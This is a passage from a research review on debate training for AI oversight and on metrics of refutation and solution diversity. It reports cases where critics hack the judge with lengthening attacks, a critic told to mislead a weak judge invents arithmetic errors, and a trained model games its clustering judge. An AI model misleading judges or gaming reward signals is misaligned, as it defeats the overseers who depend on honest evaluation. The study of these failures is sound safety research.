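Kenton and colleagues' experiments at DeepMind had a similar design but produced a better critic. In their first attempts, which had no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues concluded that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restricts the players. With critiques capped at 50 to 150 words, debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training with an answer key. The judge's verdicts also stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic.

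Kenton and colleagues identified two main strategies used by the critic from a partly automated reading of the transcripts. The critic pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether numbers should be real or complex, but this rarely won a majority of the votes.

One published critique shows how good the first strategy could be. The proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers, which it reduced to finding when a certain cubic equation has three positive roots. It used the value at which the cubic's graph first has a flat point and arrived at a minimum of about 15.86, but a flat point is necessary for three real roots, not sufficient. The critic replied that the equation has only one real root at this value, so no three positive numbers can produce it. This objection is correct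 and decisive, as the true minimum is $22\sqrt{11} - 57$, or about 15.97.

Even so, we can't tell from the two strategies how many kinds of flaw the critic tried. "Unjustified claim" could cover hundreds of different mathematical errors or a few that kept coming back. The critic was also prompted to name the single error that changes the outcome, so one critique is little evidence of the range of flaws the critic could find. Measuring that range would require sampling many critiques of the same solution and sorting them by flaw.

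The win rate can't replace this count, because a critic can earn the same reward with one effective objection as with ten. The win rate also depends heavily on the judge, since the same arguments can evidently look stronger to one judge than to another. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave different judges debates from the same set to read. The debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance.

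A steady win rate can also mean that both players are improving at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues dealt with this by matching each version of a player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and then seemed to stop, while the proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through. This method is much more informative than a self-play win rate, but, like a flat reward curve, it does not guarantee that training explored widely.

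Another of their experiments gives some reason to suspect that the critic had more to learn. They froze the proposer and rewarded the model for correctly labelling solutions as right or wrong, using an answer key, and it learned to do this fairly well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were noisy or hard to change. I put limited weight on this, since a model can detect that a solution is wrong without being able to locate the error.

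Proposer accuracy is an even less direct measure of the critic's search. In the research update, it rose while the critic was making spurious attacks, and it also rose in consultancy, which has no critic. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version with a weakened judge and a critic instructed to mislead that judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Rising accuracy is a good sign for the proposer, but it can occur whether the critic has found many kinds of flaw, a few, or none.

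Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that under-exploration in debate training can also be confined to one subject area. A pooled win rate or accuracy would largely hide it.

### Whether a stronger critic helps

If wide searching matters, critics that search harder should lead to better verdicts or better answers. The evidence for this is surprisingly thin.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported the first positive result for debate training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Two copies of Llama 3 8B argued for assigned answers to questions about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points.

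Refutation seems to have contributed little to the judge's accuracy. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading two sets of speeches whose writers never saw each other's arguments. Single-round debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-round debates. The debaters did learn to use more evidence, and by the end of training their speeches contained 96% more quoted words.

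*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports the same conclusion, though it involved no training. Stronger models proposed and criticised solutions to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and weaker models judged them. For three of the five model pairings, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts in those three pairings unchanged.

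One good critique can help the judge a lot, mostly by preventing the judge from accepting false answers. But a test in which one critique is enough shows little about how many other flaws the critic could have found. The researchers add that later speeches might still help in training, for example by encouraging exploration, and that their setup could not detect this.

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments, in which researchers chose among 50 sampled critiques of each solution, separated the effect of having a critic from the effect of having a stronger one. On 28 questions in programming, logic and formal proof, adding an ordinary critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing stronger critiques gave essentially no further improvement on average, both on the coding questions and on the logic and proof questions.

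This result has at least two possible explanations. An ordinary critique may usually have contained the decisive flaw already, or the 50 critiques may have kept repeating the same few objections, so that selecting among them mostly changed the wording. Grouping the critiques in each set by the flaw they identify would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers reported only win rates and accuracy. They also suggest that the questions may have been too easy and warn that their method can't detect small benefits.

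To save money, the researchers turned off the models' private reasoning, so a critic would often raise several supposed flaws in front of the judge, find that they were not flaws, and only then reach a real one. By then the judge would trust the critic less because of its earlier mistakes, even though the critic would score highly on a count of distinct complaints.

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training against a fixed critic did no better than training with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This doesn't necessarily contradict the best-of-n result. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn habits that beat a fixed critic on many questions, whereas choosing among samples doesn't train the model, so nothing carries over from one question to the next. A direct comparison on the same tasks would be more informative than either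 result alone.

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, ran a controlled test in another field, law. A student model drafted a legal argument, an adversary attacked it, and the student earned a "survival" reward if the argument held up. A citation checker kept either side from winning with invented authorities. The control model had comparable training without the adversary or the survival reward. An independent judge, who didn't know which model wrote which argument, preferred the adversarially trained model 28 times and the control 29 times, with nine ties. In a follow-up with a stronger adversary, the judge preferred each model 32 times.

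Kim describes these as small pilot experiments. A score of 28 out of 57 is compatible with a true win rate from a little under 40% to a little over 60%, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Kim's robustness score failed because it depended on the overlap between the authorities cited in the argument and a list of correct ones. A competent adversary relies on law that favours the other side, so it doesn't cite the authorities on that list. Its rebuttals therefore had almost no effect on the score, which in practice counted how many listed authorities the student had found. Adversarial training also appeared to have a 29% advantage on 18 cases, but this became a slight deficit on 29 cases, 28 of which were ties. Any fixed list of annotated flaws carries a similar risk, since an excellent counterargument missing from the list would receive no credit.

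### What debate studies report

A literature search up to early December 2026 found no published debate training results that include self-BLEU, embedding spread, cluster coverage or any other measure of how varied the critics' refutations were. It also found none that include the share of a known set of flaws that the critic correctly identified. Researchers may have unpublished logs that would let them calculate these figures.

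Few studies have used debate to train models. Carro and colleagues list three in their survey of earlier work: Arnesen's, the research update and the DeepMind paper. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) also tried to train small Llama models with prover-estimator debate, the protocol that theorists designed to counter obfuscated arguments. The models barely learned. The prover's reward stayed mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the starting model's. Guan and Hou say that they did not build a test set of hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

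| Study | Main quantities reported | Closest thing to a measure of search |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Win rate, judge accuracy | Number of quoted words, share of quotations repeated |
| Research update on debate games | Proposer accuracy, judge's agreement with the answer key, rejection of correct solutions | Critic strategies named from transcripts |
| Kenton and colleagues | Reward, proposer accuracy, reliability of the judge, win rates between versions | Critic strategies named from transcripts |
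| Guan and Hou | Prover reward, accuracy of the estimator's probabilities, drift from the starting model | None |
| Kim (adversarial self-play) | Win rate, recall of listed authorities | Number of the adversary's citations that passed the checker |

The rate of repeated quotations is the closest thing to a measure of variety. Arnesen and colleagues found that when a model trained without an opponent gave a second speech, 98% of the material it quoted had already appeared in its first, which is good evidence that the model had nothing new to offer. But the figure only covers repetition within one exchange, and it counts quotations rather than refutations, so it would miss a critic that made the same bad argument each time with a new quotation.

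Researchers have learned more from reading transcripts than from any of these numbers, because that is how they discovered both the spurious critiques and the quibbling over wording. But reading transcripts is slow. The research update used 512 debates per training step, so a run of 100 steps, the length its researchers used to estimate costs, contains 51,200 debates. A reader who samples a few dozen will notice the critic's dominant habit, but could easily miss a kind of refutation that the critic tried rarely or gave up early.

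Language models can do some of this reading. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a study of AI systems that propose and refine scientific hypotheses, a language model split the critiques into 332 demands. It judged that the systems had conceded 61% of them, answered 27%, partly addressed 9% and dropped 3%. An evaluator could do the same with the critiques from a debate run, but would still have to group the demands by flaw and check each one. Many of the 332 demands may ask for the same thing, and a system can concede a point that is wrong.

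Arcadia Alignment's critiques would be a good place to try this, because the tasks come with automatic checks of whether a solution is correct. The expensive step, generating the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals at about $500 per question, is already done.

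## Benchmarks of text diversity: does a metric respond to wording or to meaning?

Debate studies don't report self-BLEU or embedding spread, so the evidence on what these metrics respond to comes from research on text generation. To test a metric, researchers create sets of texts with different, known levels of diversity and check whether the metric's scores order the sets correctly by diversity.

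### Form and content

Much of this work goes back to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020), which separated form diversity, or variety of expression, from content diversity, or variety of meaning. Suppose someone arrives late and asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. The replies "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ in form but mean the same thing, while "Not much" and "Pretty much everything" differ in content. In the median example, Critic A had high form diversity and almost no content diversity, because it reworded one flaw six times.

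Tevet and Berant ran two tests. In the decoding test, a language model wrote ten responses to each prompt at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). In the content test, crowd workers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content, then reworded one of them five times. Both sets of five varied in wording, but only the first varied in content.

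The two tests ranked the metrics differently. For replies in online conversations, the share of distinct word sequences, a metric similar to self-BLEU, had a rank correlation of 0.89 with temperature but only 0.34 with content diversity. The corresponding correlations were 0.80 and 0.59 for the average distance between Sentence-BERT embeddings, which is essentially embedding spread, and 0.81 and 0.63 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant concluded that raising the temperature mostly changes form. For debate training, this means sampling critiques at a higher temperature could improve self-BLEU a lot without producing many new objections.

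They also measured how often each metric could tell a set of texts with high content diversity from one with low content diversity, given the best possible cut-off. Guessing would be right half the time. Across three writing tasks, accuracy was 67% to 77% for word sequences, 79% to 90% for Sentence-BERT embeddings, and 81% to 95% for human raters. Embeddings clearly did better than word sequences, and human raters did better than embeddings, though by only two points in the conversation task.

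Sentence-BERT kept its lead in a later test on the same data. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how well a language model can predict each text given the others, and this metric scored below Sentence-BERT on all nine comparisons. They also found a confound in the content test. The reworded responses often repeat one unusually dramatic ending, so the low-diversity sets differ from the others in more than diversity.

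Two features of the test limit how well its results apply to critics. Tevet and Berant kept wording varied in both kinds of set, partly because they thought it almost impossible to vary content without varying form. The test therefore has no set like Critic C's, which named three different flaws in the same sentence pattern. They also found in a pilot that people give a low diversity rating to sets that are varied but badly written, so they told raters to ignore quality. That makes sense for small talk, but an evaluator of debate training mostly wants to know whether a critique is any good.

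### Paraphrases and nonsense

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) tested how diversity metrics behave when the quality of the text varies. In the main task, a model receives a few concepts, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and writes sensible sentences that use all of them. The researchers took sets of four sentences and made some sets less diverse by replacing sentences with paraphrases of others in the same set. They also made low-quality sets by asking for grammatical nonsense or by shuffling the words.

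GPT-4o supplied the diversity ratings for the comparison. On a sample of pairs of sets, it agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on which set was more diverse. The humans agreed with one another only moderately, so their judgments are somewhat noisy.

The table gives average scores for sets that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Zhang and colleagues subtracted self-BLEU from one, so a higher score means a more diverse set in every row, though the scales differ between rows.

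| Metric | Original | Two sentences and a paraphrase of each | Nonsense | Shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minus self-BLEU (three-word sequences) | 79.5 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 96.8 |
| Mean embedding distance | 26.8 | 20.0 | 42.0 | 27.6 |
| Chamfer distance | 20.1 | 3.1 | 35.2 | 21.3 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 2.01 | 1.60 | 2.63 | 2.04 |

Self-BLEU scores differed on average between the original and paraphrased sets, but they overlapped so heavily that the metric often misclassified individual sets. Chamfer distance, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, separated the two much better. It was far lower for the paraphrased sets because every sentence in them has a close paraphrase in the same set.

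The results are more worrying for low-quality text. Among sets from GPT-4 Turbo, self-BLEU agreed with the ratings on only 27.6% of pairs, far worse than guessing, while the best embedding metric agreed on 81.1%. Zhang and colleagues recommend content-based metrics for this reason. But they never paired a good set with a bad one, so the 81.1% does not show that the metric scores sensible text above nonsense. The averages in the table suggest that it usually doesn't, because all four metrics scored nonsense as more diverse than the original sentences. One version of the Vendi score gave nonsense a slightly lower score than the originals, 2.59 against 2.67, but it scored shuffled words higher.

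Zhang and colleagues conclude that any evaluation of diversity should also consider quality. A critic's fluent objection to a nonexistent error is the equivalent of grammatical nonsense. A critic that invents a different error every time could easily look more exploratory than one that keeps to the real flaws.

### Variety, balance and disparity

"Diverse" can also mean several things even when every text is sensible. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, the benchmark in which Su and colleagues advised against mean distance, splits diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly the texts are divided among them, and disparity is how different the categories are. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) argues that different ideas of diversity can be compared only once the elements and categories are clear.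 For debate training, each critique is an element and each flaw is a category.

In the median function, a critic that names the missing sort, the even-length error and the crash on an empty list has a variety of three. If 98 of its 100 critiques are about the missing sort and one is about each of the other flaws, the variety is still three but the balance is poor. Disparity depends on how different the flaws are from each other. A missing sort and a crash on an empty list are fairly different, whereas two arithmetic slips in neighbouring lines are much alike.

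Exploration breadth is variety. Poor balance can mean only that the critic has learned which flaw wins, although it can easily miss a flaw it rarely tries. Disparity matters least, because an evaluator would want to count two decisive slips in full even if they were very similar.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures separately on variety, balance and disparity. They built sequences of five 10,000-item datasets that changed one component and held the others fixed. For variety, they increased the number of categories from 10 to 50. For balance, they changed the distribution across categories from even to heavily skewed. For disparity, they spread 50 categories over a growing number of distinct broader groups. One version of the benchmark used artificial points arranged in clusters. The other used Wikipedia sentences, with an article's topic as the category and a broader subject area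 as the group.

On the artificial points, six measures tracked all three components well. No measure reached that standard on Wikipedia. The average correlation for mean distance fell to about half of what it had been on the artificial points, while the best alternatives held up better:

| Measure | What it captures | Average correlation on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Graph entropy | How evenly each text's distances to the others are spread | 0.88 |
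| Chamfer distance | Average distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.82 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct texts | 0.77 |

Su and colleagues recommend measuring variety by Chamfer distance or by the total length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the texts.

No measure responded to only one component of diversity. So if a critic's score rises, the critic may have found a new kind of flaw, divided its attempts more evenly, or moved to a more distant subject, and we can't tell which from the score.

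The results also depend on the embedding model. With one model, mean distance was weak on both variety and balance. With another it was strong on balance but still weak on variety, and with a third it was reasonable on both. Graph entropy's correlation with disparity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when the model was changed. Anyone who tracks a critic over training should therefore fix the embedding model at the start and check the conclusion with a second one.

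Better measures of distance don't fix the problem in the median example. Using the same invented vectors, the recommended measures give:

| Measure | Critic A (one flaw) | Critic B (no flaws) | Critic C (three flaws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Length of shortest network | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Graph entropy | 6.6 | 7.8 | 6.9 |

All three rank Critic B first, as mean distance did. Critic C's Chamfer distance is zero because the critic wrote each sentence twice. If the evaluator deletes the repeats, the distance rises to 0.09 and Critic C comes first, though it has found nothing new.

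Exact repeats cause problems in real data too. *PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) proposes a diversity measure based on the shape of the cloud of embeddings and tests it on the texts from Tevet and Berant's study. In the story task, 58.1% of the sets contained exact repeats, and human ratings depended strongly on how many unique endings a set had. The standard version of the measure gives no weight to repeats, so it agreed less well with human ratings until the repeats were removed. Evaluators of critics have to decide whether a repeated refutation should lower the score. It shouldn't if the score is meant to measure exploration breadth, because the critic has still found the flaw.

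### Topic labels and true refutations

One of the benchmark's researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their Wikipedia topic label. For example, a sentence about where an inventor studied electronics was labeled "Prisons" because it came from an article about the hand-held metal detector. These mismatches were about equally common at every level of diversity, so they probably didn't change the rankings much.

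Even perfect labels would only identify a sentence's topic. "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" have the same topic, so a metric could score perfectly on the benchmark without distinguishing them. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a metric favours correct critiques over incorrect ones, or decisive flaws over trivial ones. Ba and colleagues warn that their own measure doesn't assess quality or factuality either.

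Embeddings often fail to distinguish even arguments that support a claim from arguments that attack it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that the usual definition of semantic similarity rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested embedding models on retrieving arguments for or against a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the models in the robustness checks by Su and colleagues, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Training on this task cut that figure to 2%, but on another set of arguments the same training raised the share that took the right side but addressed the wrong claim from 5.6% to 12.9%.

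Retrieval and measuring diversity are different tasks, but both rely on the same similarities between texts. The critic in the research update on debate games would be a hard case because its opening agreement and closing attack discuss the same solution, so their embeddings could be very similar.

*Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (Stasaski and Hearst, 2022) introduces a metric that responds to disagreement. A language model checks every pair of replies, adding a point if one contradicts the other, subtracting a point if one implies the other, and otherwise leaving the score unchanged. When weighted by the model's confidence, the score correlated at 0.62 with content diversity in Tevet and Berant's conversation task, close to the human raters' 0.63. Sentence-BERT reached 0.59, but the margins of error of the two metrics overlap, so the new one isn't clearly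 better.

This scoring would work poorly for refutations. Two correct critiques can't contradict each other, so every point for a contradiction means at least one critique is wrong. A critic that says a total is too high and then says it is too low gains a point, while one that names two separate real flaws usually gains nothing. The check for implication looks more useful. The number of implications alone correlated with human diversity ratings at −0.65, about as strongly as the full metric. If two critiques imply each other, they probably identify the same flaw, so an evaluator could use the check to group critiques before verifying one from each group.

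### A content metric as a collapse alarm

These metrics can arguably serve as an alarm without recognising good refutations. If a critic raised many kinds of objection early in training and now raises only one, a metric sensitive to content should fall, and someone can then read the transcripts. Embedding scores take so little compute that they can be calculated throughout a run.

There is decent evidence that diversity metrics can detect when a model's responses become less varied. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt from four successive stages of OLMo 2, an open language model. On one set of prompts, their diversity score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after training on example answers, 0.29 after training on preferences and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. A wording metric and an embedding metric showed the same loss, so almost any measure may detect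 a large collapse in diversity.

Diversity of meaning can also collapse while wording stays varied. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly edit the code of a machine-learning experiment and keep the edits that improve a score. Over 500 rounds, the textual difference between edits stayed almost flat. The researchers also embedded a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose and grouped the descriptions by meaning. The number of active groups fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, gains on the score used to select edits were 2.0 to 2.6 times those on separate tests.

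This is probably the best case for a content alarm in debate training, because a critic also repeats whatever wins votes. The method should carry over fairly directly, with the flaw that each critique alleges summarised in one sentence and the summaries then grouped. It isn't clear that the narrowing caused the inflated gains, because He and colleagues reduced both with a remedy that did two things. It favoured rarely tried kinds of edit, and it undid changes whenever a separate test disagreed too much with the agent's score.

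Measured diversity can rise even when a model's outputs have become useless. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), models trained for diversity drifted into repeating meaningless tokens, but the tokens differed from run to run, so the measured distance between runs increased. Khoriaty and colleagues likewise warn that responses can count as diverse on their metric and still "fail uniformly". Low measured diversity is also not always a problem, since it can come from a critic that has learned to go straight to the fatal flaw.

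A fall in the score is therefore a good reason to read transcripts, but a steady score is only weak evidence that the critic is still searching. Evaluators could make falls easier to interpret by testing every checkpoint on the same false answers. They could also have someone check a few critiques for correctness each time, to catch a critic whose objections stay varied but stop being true.

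## Mathematics solutions: new wording counted as new strategy

Critiques of the same answer usually share much of their wording, because they quote the same steps and use the same symbols, and sometimes the flaw is stated in only one line. Solutions to a mathematics problem also overlap heavily, which makes them a better stand-in for critiques than chat replies, which can differ in nearly every word. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used mathematics solutions to test whether diversity metrics respond to the strategy behind a solution or only to how it is written.

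### What counts as a different approach

Under their definition, two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way the solution sets up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as working with coordinates or reasoning from the figure itself

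Differences in wording, notation, layout and level of detail don't count.

The researchers took 20 problems from MATH and made four pairs of model-written solutions for each. Two annotators from a group of 17 labelled each of the 80 pairs as using the same approach or different approaches. They agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% for algebra but only 67% for geometry and for counting and probability, where guessing would give about 50%. So even people with technical degrees find some of these distinctions hard.

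An approach isn't quite the same as a refutation. A critic can show that 91 is not prime by dividing it by 7, or by writing it as 100 − 9 and factoring the difference of squares. Those are arguably two approaches, but they expose the same flaw. A critic can also use one technique, such as testing small cases, to expose two unrelated flaws. Still, a metric that counts reworded solutions as new approaches is unlikely to do better with critiques.

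### Shared scaffolding and paraphrase

Lee and colleagues first compared the human labels with embedding distance and with bigram distance, which is larger when two texts share fewer two-word sequences. Both metrics sometimes put solutions with the same method far apart and solutions with different methods close together. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic but did the algebra differently, while a third used another method with notation much like the second's. Both metrics put the second solution closer to the third than to the first.

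The researchers traced the errors to two causes. One is shared scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions contain whatever their approach, such as restated conditions, standard setup and the line with the final answer. To measure it, they scored each word by the share of correct solutions to that problem that contain it, then averaged the scores over all the words. The median problem scored 61.2%. On problems above the median, both metrics were much worse at distinguishing same-approach pairs from different-approach pairs, because only a small part of the text reflects the approach.

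The other cause is paraphrase. The researchers rewrote solutions while keeping the approach fixed. The lighter rewrites changed only local wording or notation, for example turning $y = mx + b$ into $mx - y + b = 0$. These changes alone pushed pairs of solutions with the same approach further apart than the original pairs with different approaches. Changing the overall format as well made little further difference.

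Both problems probably affect critiques of a single answer. Two critiques of the median function might each include an explanation of what a median is, the line `return l[k]` and the conclusion that the code fails. The only difference that matters might be the few words identifying the flaw, which could be a failure to sort in one critique and the mishandling of even lengths in the other. Rewordings of a single flaw, like Critic A's, can look quite different from one another.

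Embeddings may capture a solution's strategy better if some of the surrounding text is removed first. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, deleted the final answers from solutions, embedded the remaining reasoning and grouped it using a distance threshold chosen from human labels. On held-out pairs, their groups matched human judgments of strategy with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. By contrast, *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026) found that embeddings of whole responses often failed to separate known types of solution to an arithmetic puzzle. Embeddings can therefore help identify strategies, but an evaluator has to prepare the text and calibrate the threshold. To calibrate it for critiques, the evaluator would need people to label which ones name the same flaw.

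### A model that sorts solutions by approach

Human labels for 80 pairs are too few to study training, so Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the correct solutions to each problem into clusters. In early trials, the model often separated solutions that differed only in presentation. The final prompt lists differences to ignore and tells the model to merge solutions when in doubt.

This judge matched the human reference labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It made only two mistakes on the 64 pairs where both annotators agreed, which implies that it disagreed with the reference label on 10 of the 16 contested pairs. Its high overall agreement comes mostly from the clear cases. Contested cases may also be common among critiques, and *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* warns that the number of distinct groups may change with the rule for calling two items equivalent.

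The researchers kept only problems with at least three distinct approaches that a small model could carry out, which left 469 for evaluation. A problem with one workable method can't show whether a model knows others. Evaluators of critics have the same difficulty with answers that contain only one flaw.

### Telling two approaches from three

The main test compares two sets of four solutions to the same problem, where one set contains one more approach than the other. A metric passes if it gives the set with more approaches the higher score. The sets contain one and two approaches in the first tier, two and three in the second, and three and four in the third.

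Lee and colleagues tested self-BLEU, bigram distance, embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a metric that uses a language model to break solutions into steps before comparing embeddings. All five performed well in the first tier, but their performance dropped substantially in the second and third. Using four other embedding models didn't fix this for embedding distance, and problems from OlympiadBench, a harder collection, showed the same overall pattern.

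In comparisons of individual pairs, embedding distance was the weakest metric for all three models that wrote the solutions, and bigram distance was the strongest for two of them. Tevet and Berant found the opposite on short everyday texts, so a metric's success on such texts is a poor guide to how well it will work on technical arguments.

For metrics that average over pairs, part of the cause is that average distance levels off as the number of kinds grows, as in the median example. Four solutions make six pairs, and the number of pairs that mix approaches is zero with one approach, four with two, five with three and six with four. Each approach after the second therefore adds little to the average compared with the noise from wording.

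This is a serious problem for anyone tracking a critic late in training. Most metrics should change when a critic that used only one objection learns a second. But if the critic already uses several, the discovery that matters may be one more kind of flaw, which a metric could easily miss. Similarly, a content alarm would probably go off if the critic collapsed to a single objection, but it might not if the critic lost its objections one at a time.

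### Training for surface variety

Researchers have tried to prevent such losses in mathematics by rewarding variety during training. Lee and colleagues tested two of these methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. One, DQO, rewards a spread of embeddings. The other, DIVER, gives correct solutions a bonus for differing from the other attempts. It measures the difference either by how much the wording overlaps or by the share of equations that no other attempt contains.

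To measure the result, they estimated how many approaches would appear in 16 correct solutions. If a model has produced $M$ correct solutions to a problem and $n_i$ of them use approach $i$, the expected number of approaches in a random sample of $N$ is

$$\text{cov}@N = \sum_i \left[1 - \frac{\binom{M-n_i}{N}}{\binom{M}{N}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that the sample misses approach $i$. Suppose a model's 64 correct solutions use two approaches. If 32 solutions use each approach, coverage at 16 samples is almost exactly 2. If 60 use one and four use the other, coverage is 1.69. The measure therefore falls when an approach becomes rare, even before it disappears. Fixing the number of correct solutions also prevents a model from scoring higher just by being right more often.

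| Training | Coverage at 16, 3B model | Coverage at 16, 7B model | First-try accuracy on OlympiadBench, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 1.96 | 15.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.79 | 1.76 | 27.8% |
| DQO, embedding spread | 1.85 | 1.51 | 26.5% |
| DIVER, wording | 1.52 | 1.52 | 28.2% |
| DIVER, equations | 1.88 | 1.57 | 29.3% |

Every trained model covered fewer approaches than its base model. On the 3B model, the diversity methods had no clear benefit over ordinary reinforcement learning. Two appeared slightly better, but this didn't hold up over three random seeds, where ordinary training averaged 1.71 and the diversity methods between 1.61 and 1.75, with standard deviations of around 0.1. Scores from a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also showed no clear benefit. On the 7B model, all three diversity methods did worse than ordinary training.

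Yet DIVER maintained the surface variety it rewarded. Between steps 25 and 100 of training, textual diversity rose, and 80.6% of the gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach. But most pairs probably shared an approach anyway. In the 60-to-4 example, 88% of pairs do, so if every distance grew equally, most of the increase would still come from same-approach pairs. The equation results are stronger evidence, because sets of solutions with one approach came to contain many more distinct equations, while sets that mixed two approaches changed little.

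*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which introduced DIVER, argues that the method's gains are more than surface variation because a language model ranked DIVER's reasoning above that of the other methods. This doesn't conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding, since a model can reason better while using fewer approaches.

### Rewarding the clusters themselves

If surface metrics make poor rewards, an alternative is to reward the number of approaches that a judge identifies. Lee and colleagues tried this on the 3B model. GPT-5.2 was too expensive to run throughout training, so they used an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to sort the solutions into clusters by approach. Each correct solution received a bonus that shrank as the size of its cluster, $n$, grew. One version used $1/\sqrt{n}$, another used a smoothed form of this, and a third used $1/n$. With $1/n$,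 the bonuses for a problem add up to the number of clusters, which effectively rewards cluster coverage. Eight correct solutions earn a total of 1 if the judge identifies one approach and 8 if it identifies eight.

| Training of the 3B model | Coverage, judge used in training | Coverage, held-out GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1.70 | 1.79 |
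| Bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ | 1.66 | 1.43 |
| Smoothed bonus | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Bonus of $1/n$ | 1.71 | 1.49 |

With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ bonus, coverage fell by 18% according to the judge used in training and by 38% according to the held-out judge. Measured by the training judge, the bonus did about as well as ordinary training, but all three versions did considerably worse when measured by the held-out judge. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that the training judge would count as different, without finding new ways to solve the problems.

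Cluster coverage failed the reward test from the start of the report here, even though the same kind of sorting had agreed well with people's judgments when nobody was training against it. A critic that earns a bonus for each kind of flaw a model recognises could similarly present one flaw in several forms that the model counts as different.

Other researchers have had more success with related rewards, though their checks differ. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, also gave more weight to correct solutions in small clusters. On 20 competition problems, the trained model found more of the known human methods than the original model on four problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known methods, up from two. However, the comparison was with the original model, and it counted methods over 32 attempts without holding the number of correct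 attempts equal, so a model that solved a problem more often had more chances to show a second method.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) scored whole sets of solutions by multiplying their average accuracy by the share of distinct strategies. The number of strategies among correct solutions rose steadily, whereas it stayed flat when each solution received its own bonus. The judge that supplied the reward also counted the strategies, so the result has the weakness that Lee and colleagues exposed. The model also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts, which is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that judge. An incorrect solution can gain credit for being different, which would be risky in debate training because a critic might gain credit for a new kind of false objection.

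Fu and colleagues rewarded models for spreading probability over correct solutions only. Eight correct solutions to a problem then contained 2.68 strategies on average, compared with 2.31 after ordinary reinforcement learning. The embedding clusters used to count strategies played no part in the reward, so this is fairly good evidence that rewarding variety can sometimes help. We can't tell from this whether the model kept all the strategies it had before training.

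Two other methods do not reward the model for a diversity score. In *ROAM-GRPO*, Duan and Thomson (2026) asked a model for a second way to solve problems it already solved reliably, checked that the new solution was sound and different, and trained the model to imitate it. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no role in training, then counted 0.25 more correct methods per problem on MATH from this model than from one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, first-try accuracy late in training was much lower, at 55.5% instead of 69.7%, though the two models were about equally likely to succeed within 16 tries.

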